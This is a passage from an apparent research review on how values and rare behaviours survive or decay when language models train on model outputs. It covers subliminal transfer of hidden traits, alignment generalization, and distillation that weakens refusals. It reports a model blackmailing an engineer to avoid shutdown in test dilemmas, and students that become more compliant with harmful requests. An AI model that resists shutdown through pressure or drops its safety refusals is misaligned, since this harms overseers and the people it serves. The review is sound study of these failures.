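Only the task-based filter sustained the structure. Guo and colleagues compare this result with the experiments in which people developed compositional languages only when they had to communicate as well as learn. A scoring model from a different family gave nearly the same result, so the filter wasn't selecting passages just because they resembled the scorer's own writing.

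Passages that fail tests of consistency and readability are often bad text, so the filter may have worked just by removing bad text, which should slow the accumulation of errors whether or not communication matters. The filter also did not stop regularization, since regular verb forms still rose by nine percentage points. Readers can understand "wringed", so it should pass a comprehension test.

Guo and colleagues also ran a control to test whether structure rose at first only because training removed inconsistencies from the human text. They began with 50,000 artificial passages with completely regular grammar. The score still rose at first, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, and later fell to 0.33. Individual runs with ordinary seed text ranged from 0.29 to 0.33 at generation 10, so a rise of 0.02 could easily be due to chance, while the decline is much more convincing.

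One of their measures appears to point the wrong way. In ordinary text, the frequency $f$ of a word falls with its rank $r$ roughly as

$$f(r)\propto r^{-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$, the Zipf exponent, is close to 1. In LLaMA-2's text it fell from 1.07 to 0.82, and Guo and colleagues interpret this as a narrowing distribution. But a smaller exponent means a flatter curve. At 1.07, the thousandth most common word is about 1,600 times rarer than the most common one, and at 0.82 it is only about 290 times rarer.

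The number of different words in LLaMA-2's text fell from 28,412 to 14,209, which is clear evidence of narrowing. The exponent fitted to the word frequencies suggests that the models used the surviving words more evenly. If the frequencies followed the two fitted curves exactly, the generation-10 text would be as varied as one that used about 3,400 words equally often, compared with about 700 for the seed text. Anyone who reported only the exponent could therefore mistake a flatter distribution for a narrower one, or miss the loss of half the vocabulary.

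Guo and colleagues list several limitations. They call the link to iterated learning a structural correspondence, not a formal equivalence, because nobody knows exactly when fine-tuning approximates Bayesian learning. They measured constructions and compositional structure only in English. Their filter scored passages but produced no replies, so it was a poor substitute for a conversation. They also took their human data from earlier studies instead of testing people and models in the same experiment.

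Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave people and models the same game. Players learned made-up words for pictures that differed in shape, color and number, then took turns naming a picture for a partner to identify. Fifteen pairs had two people, and another fifteen had one person and Meta's Llama 3 70B. The researchers compared these pairs' languages with those from earlier games between two models.

Human pairs, model pairs and mixed pairs all developed words that let them communicate. The model pairs' languages had less variation than the human pairs' and more often used one word for several pictures. This suggests that language models tolerate ambiguity more than people do, although greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most probable word, may have contributed. Mixed pairs developed languages closer to the human ones, which suggests that human partners can outweigh the models'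 tendencies.

### Rare structures or deep ones

*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026) disputes that rarity determines what disappears. Liu trained five models, ranging from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Pythia (2.8 billion), on their own outputs for ten rounds. Each round used 3,000 texts and continued from the previous round's weights.

Liu classified 17 features of language by depth, the number of nested grammatical relations each requires. A word like "however" requires none, because a writer can insert it almost anywhere. A passive sentence or a question requires two by Liu's count, and the subjunctive requires three.

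In GPT-2's text, words such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled in frequency, and hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44%. Question marks fell by 92%, regular passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. Across all five models, the rank correlation between a feature's depth and how fast it declined was 0.54, compared with 0.23 for frequency. When Liu trained GPT-2 on fresh human text in every round, the correlation with depth almost disappeared, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the pattern.

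Overall measures of complexity rose instead. GPT-2's sentences had deeper grammatical trees on average, its words became longer, and the share of different words in each 100-word stretch rose from 89% to 98%. Liu attributes the deeper trees to long chains of loosely connected phrases. Someone who checked only these averages would conclude that the writing was becoming richer.

The evidence for depth is uneven. Three shorter GPT-2 runs produced correlations of only 0.09 to 0.18. Individual features also behaved differently across models, and question marks rose by 44% in one Pythia model. All the prompts were openings of statements, which discourages questions. Exclamation marks need no grammatical structure, yet they almost vanished from GPT-2's text. Liu attributes this to their low initial frequency, so the explanation relies on rarity as well as depth.

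Liu's findings are partly compatible with those of Guo and colleagues. In both studies, irregular past tenses became less common and regular ones more common. Vocabulary can also shrink while each passage becomes more varied, because a model can avoid repeating itself within a passage and still use the same words in every passage. Liu's settings encouraged this by penalizing repeated words.

The results for passives are harder to reconcile. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, passives lasted until the ninth generation, longer than most other constructions, but their frequency fell by half or more in GPT-2 and one of Liu's Pythia models. The studies differed in their models, generation settings and ways of counting passives, and in whether each new model started afresh.

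### Starting again or carrying on

The general formula for a learner with a prior shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a model makes the careful exception in a fraction $p_t$ of conversations in generation $t$, and the next model learns from $M$ of those conversations. If a developer restarts from the same base model every time, the prior stays fixed at $\pi$, and the expected rate in the next generation is

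$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}]=\frac{Mp_t+s\pi}{M+s}$$

If the developer instead continues from the latest model, that model's rate $p_t$ replaces $\pi$. The next model's expected rate is then $p_t$, so the rate does not tend to return to an earlier level. Chance still changes the rate, though more slowly because starting from the old weights makes each change smaller, and in most lineages a rare behavior eventually disappears.

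Restarting from the base model can either preserve the exception or gradually remove it. Suppose each generation sees 10,000 conversations and the base model's habits count for as much as another 1,000. If the base model makes the exception in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, the average rate stays at that level. Even after a training set without the exception, there is about a 9% chance that it will appear in the next one. If the base model never makes the exception, each restart lowers the average rate, which falls to 39% of the original after ten generations.

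This arithmetic treats fine-tuning as a weighing of examples. That is only roughly true, but the arithmetic fits several of the experiments. In Le's experiment, only the restarted lineages eventually stopped getting worse. Guo and colleagues' models, which always restarted, changed more slowly in later generations. The team extrapolated from this slowdown to estimate that the unfiltered LLaMA-2 chain would be 95% of the way to its final state by generation 17.

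That final state was still much poorer than the base model's original writing. Although every generation restarted from LLaMA-2, which could already produce "went" and thousands of other words, those words disappeared from the output after a few rounds of training on earlier models' text.

The choice of base model matters just as much for the careful exception. If a developer created the exception during post-training and then started each generation from a model that had only been pre-trained, the exception would persist only if each teacher's outputs demonstrated it. A student that started from a model that already had the exception would have a second source for it.

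## When a value commitment counts as rare

A behavior can be uncommon because the situation that calls for it rarely arises, or because the situation arises often but the model rarely responds with that behavior. A student model learns very different things from these two kinds of data, even if the behavior appears equally often in both. The argument's third premise doesn't include this distinction. It is that the careful exception about dangerous secrets should disappear because, like an uncommon word, it seldom appears.

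### Frequency of the situation, frequency of the response

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that a sampled reply to it shows a particular behavior. This separates what users ask from what the model does. If $D(x)$ is the share of conversations of type $x$, and $p(x)$ is the elicitation probability in such a conversation, the overall rate of the behavior is

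$$r=\sum_x D(x)\,p(x)$$

For a behavior that appears only in its triggering situation, this simplifies to

$$r=f\cdot c$$

where $f$ is how often the situation arises and $c$ is the conditional rate, or how often the model shows the behavior when it does.

Suppose dangerous secrets come up in 1 of every 9,700 conversations, and the assistant makes the careful exception in 97% of them. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose a smaller privacy issue comes up in 1 of every 10 conversations, when a user talks about someone who isn't there, for instance to get help with a complaint about a coworker. In 1 of every 1,000 of these conversations, the assistant suggests leaving out a detail that person might not want shared. The overall rate is again 1 in 10,000.

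| | Dangerous secret | Absent person's privacy |
|---|---|---|
| How often the situation arises | 1 in 9,700 | 1 in 10 |
| Conditional rate | 97% | 0.1% |
| Overall rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected examples of the behavior in 10,000 conversations | 1 | 1 |
| Expected examples of the situation without the behavior | 0.03 | 999 |
| Conditional rate after sampling at a temperature of 0.9 | 97.9% | 0.046% |

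In a sample of 10,000 conversations, each behavior has about a 37% chance of not appearing. If the behavior for dangerous secrets is missing, the student has almost always seen no such situation, so it has learned nothing about how to respond. If the suggestion about the absent person is missing, the student has still seen about 1,000 situations where the assistant could have made it and didn't, which is good evidence that the assistant doesn't make such suggestions.

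The difference matters because a student also has a prior. The earlier formula for such a learner also applies within a single kind of situation. Suppose the prior counts for as much as 10 examples of the situation, with the behavior in a fraction $\pi$ of them. If $\pi$ is 20% for dangerous secrets, a student that sees no examples makes the exception 20% of the time, and one good example raises this only to 27%. After 100 dangerous secrets, 97 of them handled well, it reaches 90%. If $\pi$ were 80%, the student would do fairly well with no examples. The same 20% prior hardly matters for the absent person, where a student that sees one suggestion in 1,000 situations ends up at 0.3%.

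Selection also affects the exception and the privacy suggestion differently. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 slightly strengthens the first but more than halves the second in a single round.

A developer who wants to keep both behaviors therefore needs different training prompts for each. The teacher already responds well to dangerous secrets, but ordinary prompts hardly ever involve them. A developer could write 100 conversations that each contain a credible threat, have the teacher reply, and expect about 97 good examples. The same method would fail for absent people. In 100,000 conversations about them, the teacher would make a suggestion in only about 100, and a student trained on all of these conversations would learn the same rate of 0.1%.

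In that case the developer has to change the replies. One way is to give the teacher extra instructions while it writes the replies, then delete the instructions before training, so the student learns to respond that way without them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used this technique at Anthropic to get replies that reasoned about the ethics of a situation. Without the instructions, the teacher's replies had often avoided doing wrong without discussing the ethics.

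### What an average conditional rate can hide

A conditional rate of 0.1% might mean that the assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the privacy suggestion whenever someone mentions an absent person. It might also mean that the assistant always makes the suggestion when the detail is a medical diagnosis, and that diagnoses come up in 1 of every 1,000 such conversations. The assistant has a reliable commitment only in the second case, and the situation that triggers it is narrower than any mention of an absent person. A developer can tell the two cases apart by sampling many replies to each of many conversations and checking whether the suggestion appears occasionally in all the conversations or in every reply to a few of them.

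For harmful behaviors, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* focuses on the top of the distribution of elicitation probabilities, because the worst few queries often account for much of the risk. The 99th percentile approximates the worst query in 100, and the 99.99th the worst in 10,000. For a behavior developers want, the bottom of the distribution deserves the same attention. An assistant that makes the careful exception 97% of the time might fail at random, or it might fail whenever the threat is written in slang. In the second case, its data would contain no good responses to slang threats, so models trained on that data would have to infer the right response from other examples.

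### Principles and exceptions

Whether a student model can infer a commitment that is missing from its training data depends on the kind of commitment. Suppose an assistant warns people about gas leaks, unsafe ladders and dangerous combinations of medicines. A student trained on those warnings might also warn someone about a frayed cable, even if no cable appeared in its data, because the warning follows from a general principle that the student can learn from any of its common applications.

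A learner has to encounter "wrung" to know it, because the usual rule gives "wringed". Irregular verbs also show that a behavior can be lost even when its conditional rate is high. People who need the past tense of "wring" nearly always write "wrung", but they seldom need it, just as the assistant seldom hears a dangerous secret. Language models retrained on their own outputs still replaced "wrung" with "wringed" within three generations.

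If the careful exception is like "wrung", a student that misses it will probably apply the general rule and keep every secret. This is an inference from experiments on language, not values. The difference is important because the exception about secrets exists because someone might get hurt, whereas English speakers say "wrung" only because everyone else does.

Breaking a promise of secrecy because of a credible threat to someone's safety is an exception to the principle of keeping confidences, but it is also an application of the principle of protecting people from serious harm. A student model that had learned only the first principle would have to memorize the exception, while one that had learned both could derive it, provided it had also learned that such a threat outweighs the promise.

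Some details of the exception would be easier for a student to reconstruct because they follow from general principles. Respect for privacy implies disclosing only what is necessary, and honesty implies telling the man about the disclosure. But no general principle settles exactly how credible a threat has to be, or whether to contact the colleague, a manager or the police. Sensible people could choose differently, so a student would need examples or written guidance to make the same choice as its teacher, much as a speaker has to learn an irregular verb.

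There is some evidence that models have the relevant principles before developers train them to behave well. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models using a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they recorded a model's internal activity as it read short scenarios about that concern, then subtracted its average activity on contrasting scenarios to get a direction in the model's internal space. The models' activity separated along the same directions when they read Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern.

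Models with only pre-training already showed this pattern, and post-training changed parts of it. Yu and colleagues also shifted a model's moral judgments in predictable ways by pushing its activity along one of the directions. So a student that starts from a pre-trained model probably doesn't need its teacher's outputs to learn what care and loyalty are. But the exception also requires the student to put care for the colleague above loyalty to the person who confided in it, and having both concepts doesn't determine which takes priority.

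A model can settle such questions differently depending on what it has read about its own values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behavior. Because the examples were compatible with more than one set of values, two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. Two students trained on the same teacher's conversations could likewise handle a dangerous secret differently because they started from different models.

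### How far alignment training carries over

Alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, often has to work in situations that the training data don't cover. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

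The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a very similar temptation and didn't give in. This reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples written with the temporary ethical instructions reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them, about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%. The assistant behaved acceptably in all of these examples, so the further improvement probably came from the reasoning that accompanied its behavior.

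Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests, even though the advice looked quite different from the tests. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely.

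These results are evidence against treating values exactly like rare words. A student model won't learn the word "wrung" from a thousand sentences that don't contain it, but Claude learned to resist blackmail from conversations in which it advised other people. The gains from the best training data also persisted through reinforcement learning.

Training also carried over in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), where AI agents developed training methods for 10 known problems, one at a time. The best methods worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. One of the problems was privacy violations, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). That is close to the example about confidences,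 but a model can improve on a privacy test by disclosing less in general. The test would have to include cases where disclosure is right to show whether the model still made the exception.

Kutasov and colleagues' tests have the same limitation. Blackmail was always wrong in their dilemmas, so a model that followed a blunt rule against it would get a perfect score. The tests can show that a model applied a principle to new situations, but not that it learned when to make exceptions.

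Other evidence is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment about Anthropic's experience rather than the result of one experiment, but it comes from a team that investigates why the company's models misbehave.

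The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that worked best, but they also found clear failures along the way. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

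A student model has a decent chance of working out the exception if the teacher's outputs often explain why privacy matters and when safety matters more. If the outputs are mostly computer code and short factual answers, the student gets much less help than Claude got from a dataset designed to teach ethical reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test training a model only on another model's everyday outputs.

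It is also hard to predict which values will spread together. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained separate copies of four open models on 49 of these values, one value per copy, and measured how each copy's behavior changed on all 66. The tests were scenarios in which two values conflicted, much as secrecy and safety do.

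The similarity of two values' descriptions barely predicted how training on one value would affect the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship. Comparing the models' internal activity as they applied the values predicted this effect much better, with a correlation of 0.45, though the highest possible score for this kind of measure was 0.89. A developer who reads that a student model has learned "care for others" therefore can't safely conclude that the model will protect a third party.

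A good value can have bad side effects. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. An assistant trained to be warmer could similarly become more reluctant to break a confidence, because the person it is talking to might feel betrayed.

Value commitments may hold up better when they are related. Liu and colleagues trained a model on 64 different sets of six values and then inserted a reply that violated those values into its conversations. Models trained on sets whose values had similar internal representations were more likely to return to their trained behavior (correlation 0.43). The experiment tested resistance to a misleading conversation, so we can only guess that related commitments would also survive retraining better.

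### Four outcomes for the careful exception

After several generations of training, the exception about dangerous secrets could be in any of four states. Telling them apart takes at least three tests: a credible threat, a harmless remark that sounds violent, and a credible threat with a reminder to consider everyone's safety.

| Outcome | Credible threat | Harmless venting | Credible threat with a reminder |
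|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Discloses carefully | Keeps quiet | Discloses carefully |
| Lost | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet |
| Overextended | Discloses | Discloses | Discloses |
| Present but not shown by default | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | Discloses carefully |

A student could keep the exception because its training data included enough examples, because it inferred the right response from its principles, or because it inherited the tendency less directly. Teachers can pass on some traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits. A student that loses the exception might respond erratically instead of always keeping quiet.

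A developer who tries to prevent this loss can make the behavior too broad. If all the added examples involve a credible threat and a disclosure, a student model could learn to disclose anything that sounds violent. Suppose 1% of 9,700 conversations include violent talk, and only one of those 97 involves a credible threat. A model that reported all 97 would report 96 harmless people. The added examples should also include people who are only venting, with replies that keep their confidence.

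Counting disclosures wouldn't reveal the problem reliably. If the model also discloses in a fraction $e$ of the conversations without a dangerous secret, its overall rate is

$$r=f\cdot c+(1-f)\cdot e$$

A later model might never disclose a dangerous secret but wrongly repeat something harmless in 1 of every 10,000 other conversations. Its overall disclosure rate would still be about 1 in 10,000, the same as the original model's, but every disclosure would now be a mistake.

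The easiest failure to repair is one where the model retains an exception but doesn't show it, since a line in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) might be enough to bring it out. But prompting can stop working too, as it did for the models trained toward one side of a cultural difference. The reminder used in testing should be vague, because a model that had lost the exception could pass by following instructions if the reminder specified exactly when to disclose a secret and whom to tell.

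### Simpler values and more extreme ones

A rule becomes simpler when it loses an exception and only the shorter rule remains. "Never repeat a confidence" takes fewer words than the same rule with an exception for credible threats. The simulated learners in the language experiments favored short descriptions for much the same reason.

Whether losing a rare exception makes a model's values simpler overall depends on its other values. Suppose a model keeps secrets except when someone is in serious danger, and protects people from serious harm in every other setting. If it loses that exception, its commitment to protecting people gains a new one, for dangers it learns about in confidence. A complete description of its values may then be no shorter than before. In that case, a learner biased toward simple values would not be especially likely to drop the original exception, and might even restore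 it.

A simpler rule can also be moderate. "Never repeat a confidence" is extreme because it always puts secrecy first, and "report any mention of danger" is extreme in the opposite direction. But a student could respond to all violent talk by gently suggesting that the person speak to someone they trust. This rule is as simple as either extreme, and few people would find it alarming, but the colleague would still get no warning. The extremes also faded in the experiment with senators' tweets.

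Extreme behavior can also have causes other than simplification. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude resorted to blackmail because its safety training hadn't covered situations in which it acted on its own with software tools. They suggest it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction in which AI systems behave badly. As evidence, they found that it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude, and that training on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the misbehavior. On this account, the fictional role that filled the gap in Claude's training was neither moderate nor a simplified version of its trained values.

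## What passes from teacher to student without being shown

The calculations of sampling loss assume that a student lacks any behavior missing from its training data. But the student's prior can supply the behavior. The teacher's outputs might also carry traces of a behavior that none of them shows. In that case, a student could learn the careful exception about dangerous secrets from conversations in which nobody confides anything dangerous.

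### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported an effect of this kind in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers use a system prompt to instruct a teacher model to love cats and think about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard every reply that contains anything else. They fine-tune a student with the same base model on the remaining lists, without the cat prompt. Although the student was fine-tuned only on numbers, it often names the cat when asked for its favorite animal.

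In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) measure the effect in two ways. (Regularization here means methods that limit how much training changes a model.) They ask for the student's favorite animal in 50 wordings, and they count how often the teacher's favorite animal appears in answers to everyday requests such as "Tell me a short story". The direct questions alone can miss most of the effect. Many students answered them with "Qwen", the name of the model itself, but still mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

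Transfer depends heavily on whether the teacher and student share a base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Feng and colleagues did find weak transfer between different base models.

There is a mathematical reason to expect transfer when the starting point is shared. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, analyze a teacher whose trait comes from a small vector $\Delta$ that they add to its internal activity. The student has the same weights but begins without the vector. When it trains on the teacher's next-token probabilities, its first step goes approximately in the direction $F\Delta$, where the matrix $F$ describes how changes in internal activity affect the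 model's predictions on the training text. Whether this step leads toward the teacher depends on the sign of

$$\Delta^{\top}F\Delta\ \ge\ 0$$

This quantity is an average of variances, so it can't be negative, and the step never points away from the teacher. It points partly toward the teacher whenever the trait changes the relative probabilities of the next number, even slightly. The same reasoning applies to any small change to a shared set of weights, but not to models with unrelated weights, because a vector that produces a love of cats in one model may not do so in another.

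A student can become more like its teacher internally without behaving any differently. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that when a steering vector was added to the teacher, students always learned to imitate the vector's internal effect, whether or not they expressed the associated trait.

### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, whereas LoRA leaves them fixed and trains a small set of added ones. If a layer's weights form a 1,000 × 1,000 table, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin tables with $1{,}000\times r$ numbers each, where $r$ is the rank, so at rank 8 it trains only 16,000 numbers.

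Nief and colleagues found that, with 10,000 lists, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. After training with Qwen's default prompt, one set of students gave answers containing "wolf" 50% of the time under the same prompt but 13% under an empty one. The rate before training was 9%.

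In November 2026, Feng and colleagues traced the peak at intermediate ranks to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, though low ranks need larger steps. With the best rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and declined steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different lists, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference.

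LoRA is therefore not necessary for subliminal learning. The objection about system prompts remains unanswered, because Feng and colleagues tested their students under the default prompt used in training. They also reported each student at the learning rate that produced the strongest transfer, so their figures show how large the effect can be rather than its typical size.

The student needs so many lists mostly because sampling adds noise. Chen and colleagues found that a student given the teacher's full probabilities could recover the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists, while a student given only the numbers the teacher had generated fell well short even with tens of thousands. Each number is one random draw from the teacher's probabilities, and prolonged training on the same draws amplifies the error in them. Distillation from probabilities can therefore carry much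 more hidden information than distillation from text.

### Traits that depend on a trigger

A teacher's love of cats can affect everything it writes, but the careful exception applies only when someone reveals a danger. Dubiński and colleagues tested a trait that also depends on a trigger. They fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, and in English otherwise. The teacher then wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on its probabilities for 90,000 of them. The student saw no names or French in training, yet it answered in French 23.5% of the time when a prompt contained a woman's name and never when it contained a man's name or no name. The rate was 20.2% for women's names that the teacher hadn't seen in training.

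So the student had learned part of a conditional rule from a teacher that was never given the trigger while generating the data. This is the closest parallel in this research to the exception, although a name is much easier to recognize than a credible threat.

Some traits pass less readily. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model on an arbitrary numerical function. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text partly learned the function. When the student trained on sampled words instead, it learned to answer in the right format, but its predictions were no better than always guessing the average.

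A student can also learn the subject of a teacher's preference without learning whether the teacher loves or hates it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When the researchers asked which animal the students loved, students of cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of their answers and students of cat-hating teachers did so in 39%, up from 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did seem to matter for the color crimson. Students of the crimson-loving teacher named it as their favorite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of the crimson-hating teacher.

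If values passed from teacher to student the way a love of cats does, the student might become more alert to danger in confidential conversations without becoming more likely to protect anyone.

### Dispositions in ordinary answers

Developers usually distill from useful answers, which give a teacher's disposition more ways to show. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) adjusted the internal activity of two teacher models to make them less likely to refuse requests, each to a different degree. They had each teacher answer harmless prompts, then trained a student from the same base model on its answers. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with.

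| Strength of the adjustment | Llama-2 teacher | Its student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

König and colleagues define the transfer ratio as the share of the teacher's change that reaches the student. For the last pair of Qwen models it is $(60-6)/(92-4)$, or 61%. Qwen students picked up part of even a moderate change in their teacher. Llama students hardly changed until their teacher complied with nearly everything, and their ratio was at most about a third at the two strongest settings. A modest difference between teachers may therefore have a clear effect on students in one model family and none in another.

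These experiments weakened a protective behavior, but Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, also tried to strengthen one. They used 22 short scenarios to train one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people and another to avoid them. On a test that makes a model choose between its operational goal and avoiding harm to people, the original teacher chose to avoid harm 51% of the time, the harm-accepting copy 25% and the harm-avoiding copy 56%.

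All three then answered the same science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every teacher had answered correctly at least once, and the resulting data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They trained students from three other base models on the correct answers. The students avoided harm at different rates depending on their teacher:

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
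|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 46% | 59% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28% | 45% | 52% |

A protective disposition can thus pass from teacher to student through answers to unrelated questions, even when the two have different base models. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became less willing to take the practical option when only property was at risk. The teacher had developed the same tendency, so the students had probably learned a broader caution from it. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a teacher from the French company Mistral, the effect was weaker, and one student behaved much the same whichever teacher it learned from.

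In tests, the teacher had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. A model's willingness to refuse can therefore change separately from its willingness to give up a goal for someone's safety, and the careful exception might not transfer with either.

A small share of the words carried part of the signal. At about 2% of positions in the answers, the two modified teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "hold". When Tang and Yen excluded these positions from training, the gap between the two students was 64% smaller for Granite and 28% smaller for Qwen than when they excluded the same number of random positions. Having another model rewrite the answers changed the size of the gap but didn't remove it. Later safety training based on preferences raised harm avoidance, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided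 harm less than students of the original teacher.

Ordinary answers may also contain hints that a careful reader could find. Feng and colleagues discuss similar experiments in which a teacher passed its liking for a country or religion to a student with a different base model, even after filters had removed every answer that seemed to mention it. Follow-up work found subtle traces that people and language models could often identify. These traces would explain why ordinary answers carry traits to unrelated models better than numbers do.

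### Refusals that weaken without opposition

Hidden transfer might preserve some behaviors that are missing from the data. But students can also lose protective behaviors they already have, even if nothing in the data contradicts them.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into smaller ones from the same families, using ordinary instructions. The students could already refuse harmful requests. After distillation in the usual chat format, compliance with harmful requests on one safety test rose from 12% to 40% for the Llama student and from 18% to 31% for Qwen. On another test, Gemma's rose from 16% to 51%. When the training text left out the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, compliance was 30% for Llama, 18% for Qwen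 and 19% for Gemma.

The teacher doesn't seem to have caused most of this. Budathoki and colleagues also fine-tuned the students on reference answers without a teacher, and in the chat format Gemma's compliance reached 53% and Qwen's 32%, slightly more than with distillation. Only the Llama student complied much more often with a teacher, at 40% against 23% without one. For Gemma and Qwen, fine-tuning on ordinary answers was enough to weaken refusals.

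Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the format of the student's training text, but their evidence is mixed. When they used the chat format for the student but not the teacher, compliance rose by only one to three percentage points. The large increases in the chat format occurred when both used it.

The loss resembles a general rule replacing an exception. An assistant answers almost every ordinary request, and refusing is the exception. Data that contain only answers fit the simpler rule "always answer" just as well as the original behavior. This is only one interpretation, but training on everyday conversations would put the exception about confidences at similar risk.

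Training for reasoning can have similar side effects. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to reason step by step with the instruction-following models they came from. Models distilled from stronger reasoning teachers handled 20% of adversarial prompts safely, down from 80%.

Losses on other tests were uneven. With neutral instructions, models fine-tuned on written reasoning agreed with stereotypes about as often as before. They agreed less often when the instructions targeted a particular group, but almost four times as often when the instructions encouraged bias in general.

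The privacy results are more relevant to the assistant that keeps confidences. When the prompt included examples encouraging disclosure, the models fine-tuned on reasoning leaked personal data in 88% of cases, down from 97%. When it included examples of refusing to disclose, leaks rose from 22% to 83%. The models had become much worse at following examples of refusing, but someone who ran only the first test would conclude that privacy had improved.

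Kini and colleagues' comparisons don't show whether the teachers passed on bad dispositions or the students lost good ones that the training didn't reinforce. Either way, problem-solving ability is a poor guide to what else a student has kept. Accuracy on a set of competition-level mathematics problems rose from 49.8% to 70.8% while the other scores fell.

### When a model repeatedly teaches itself

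A protective behavior can disappear even when the first training examples demonstrate it. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used models as their own teachers. In each round, the teacher copy received the prompt with some harmless extra text, and the student copy, given only the prompt, learned to match the teacher's predictions. The updated model then became the teacher for the next round. The training prompts were 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models had refused or answered safely.

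On a separate set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B, a Microsoft model. These figures come from the point in training when harmful compliance peaked, before the models started producing nonsense. Scores on mathematics and instruction following stayed about the same, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the change.

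Two controls suggest that repeatedly updating the teacher caused the rise in compliance. In one, Abdel Sadek and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on a fixed set of its first safe answers. In the other, they never updated the teacher. Compliance didn't rise in either control, and it fell slightly with the fixed answers.

The extra text may slightly change the probabilities of the first few words of an answer. If the teacher never changes, the student can copy that shift only once, but if each student becomes the next teacher, the extra text shifts the probabilities again each time and the changes accumulate. The effect of a low sampling temperature compounds in much the same way.

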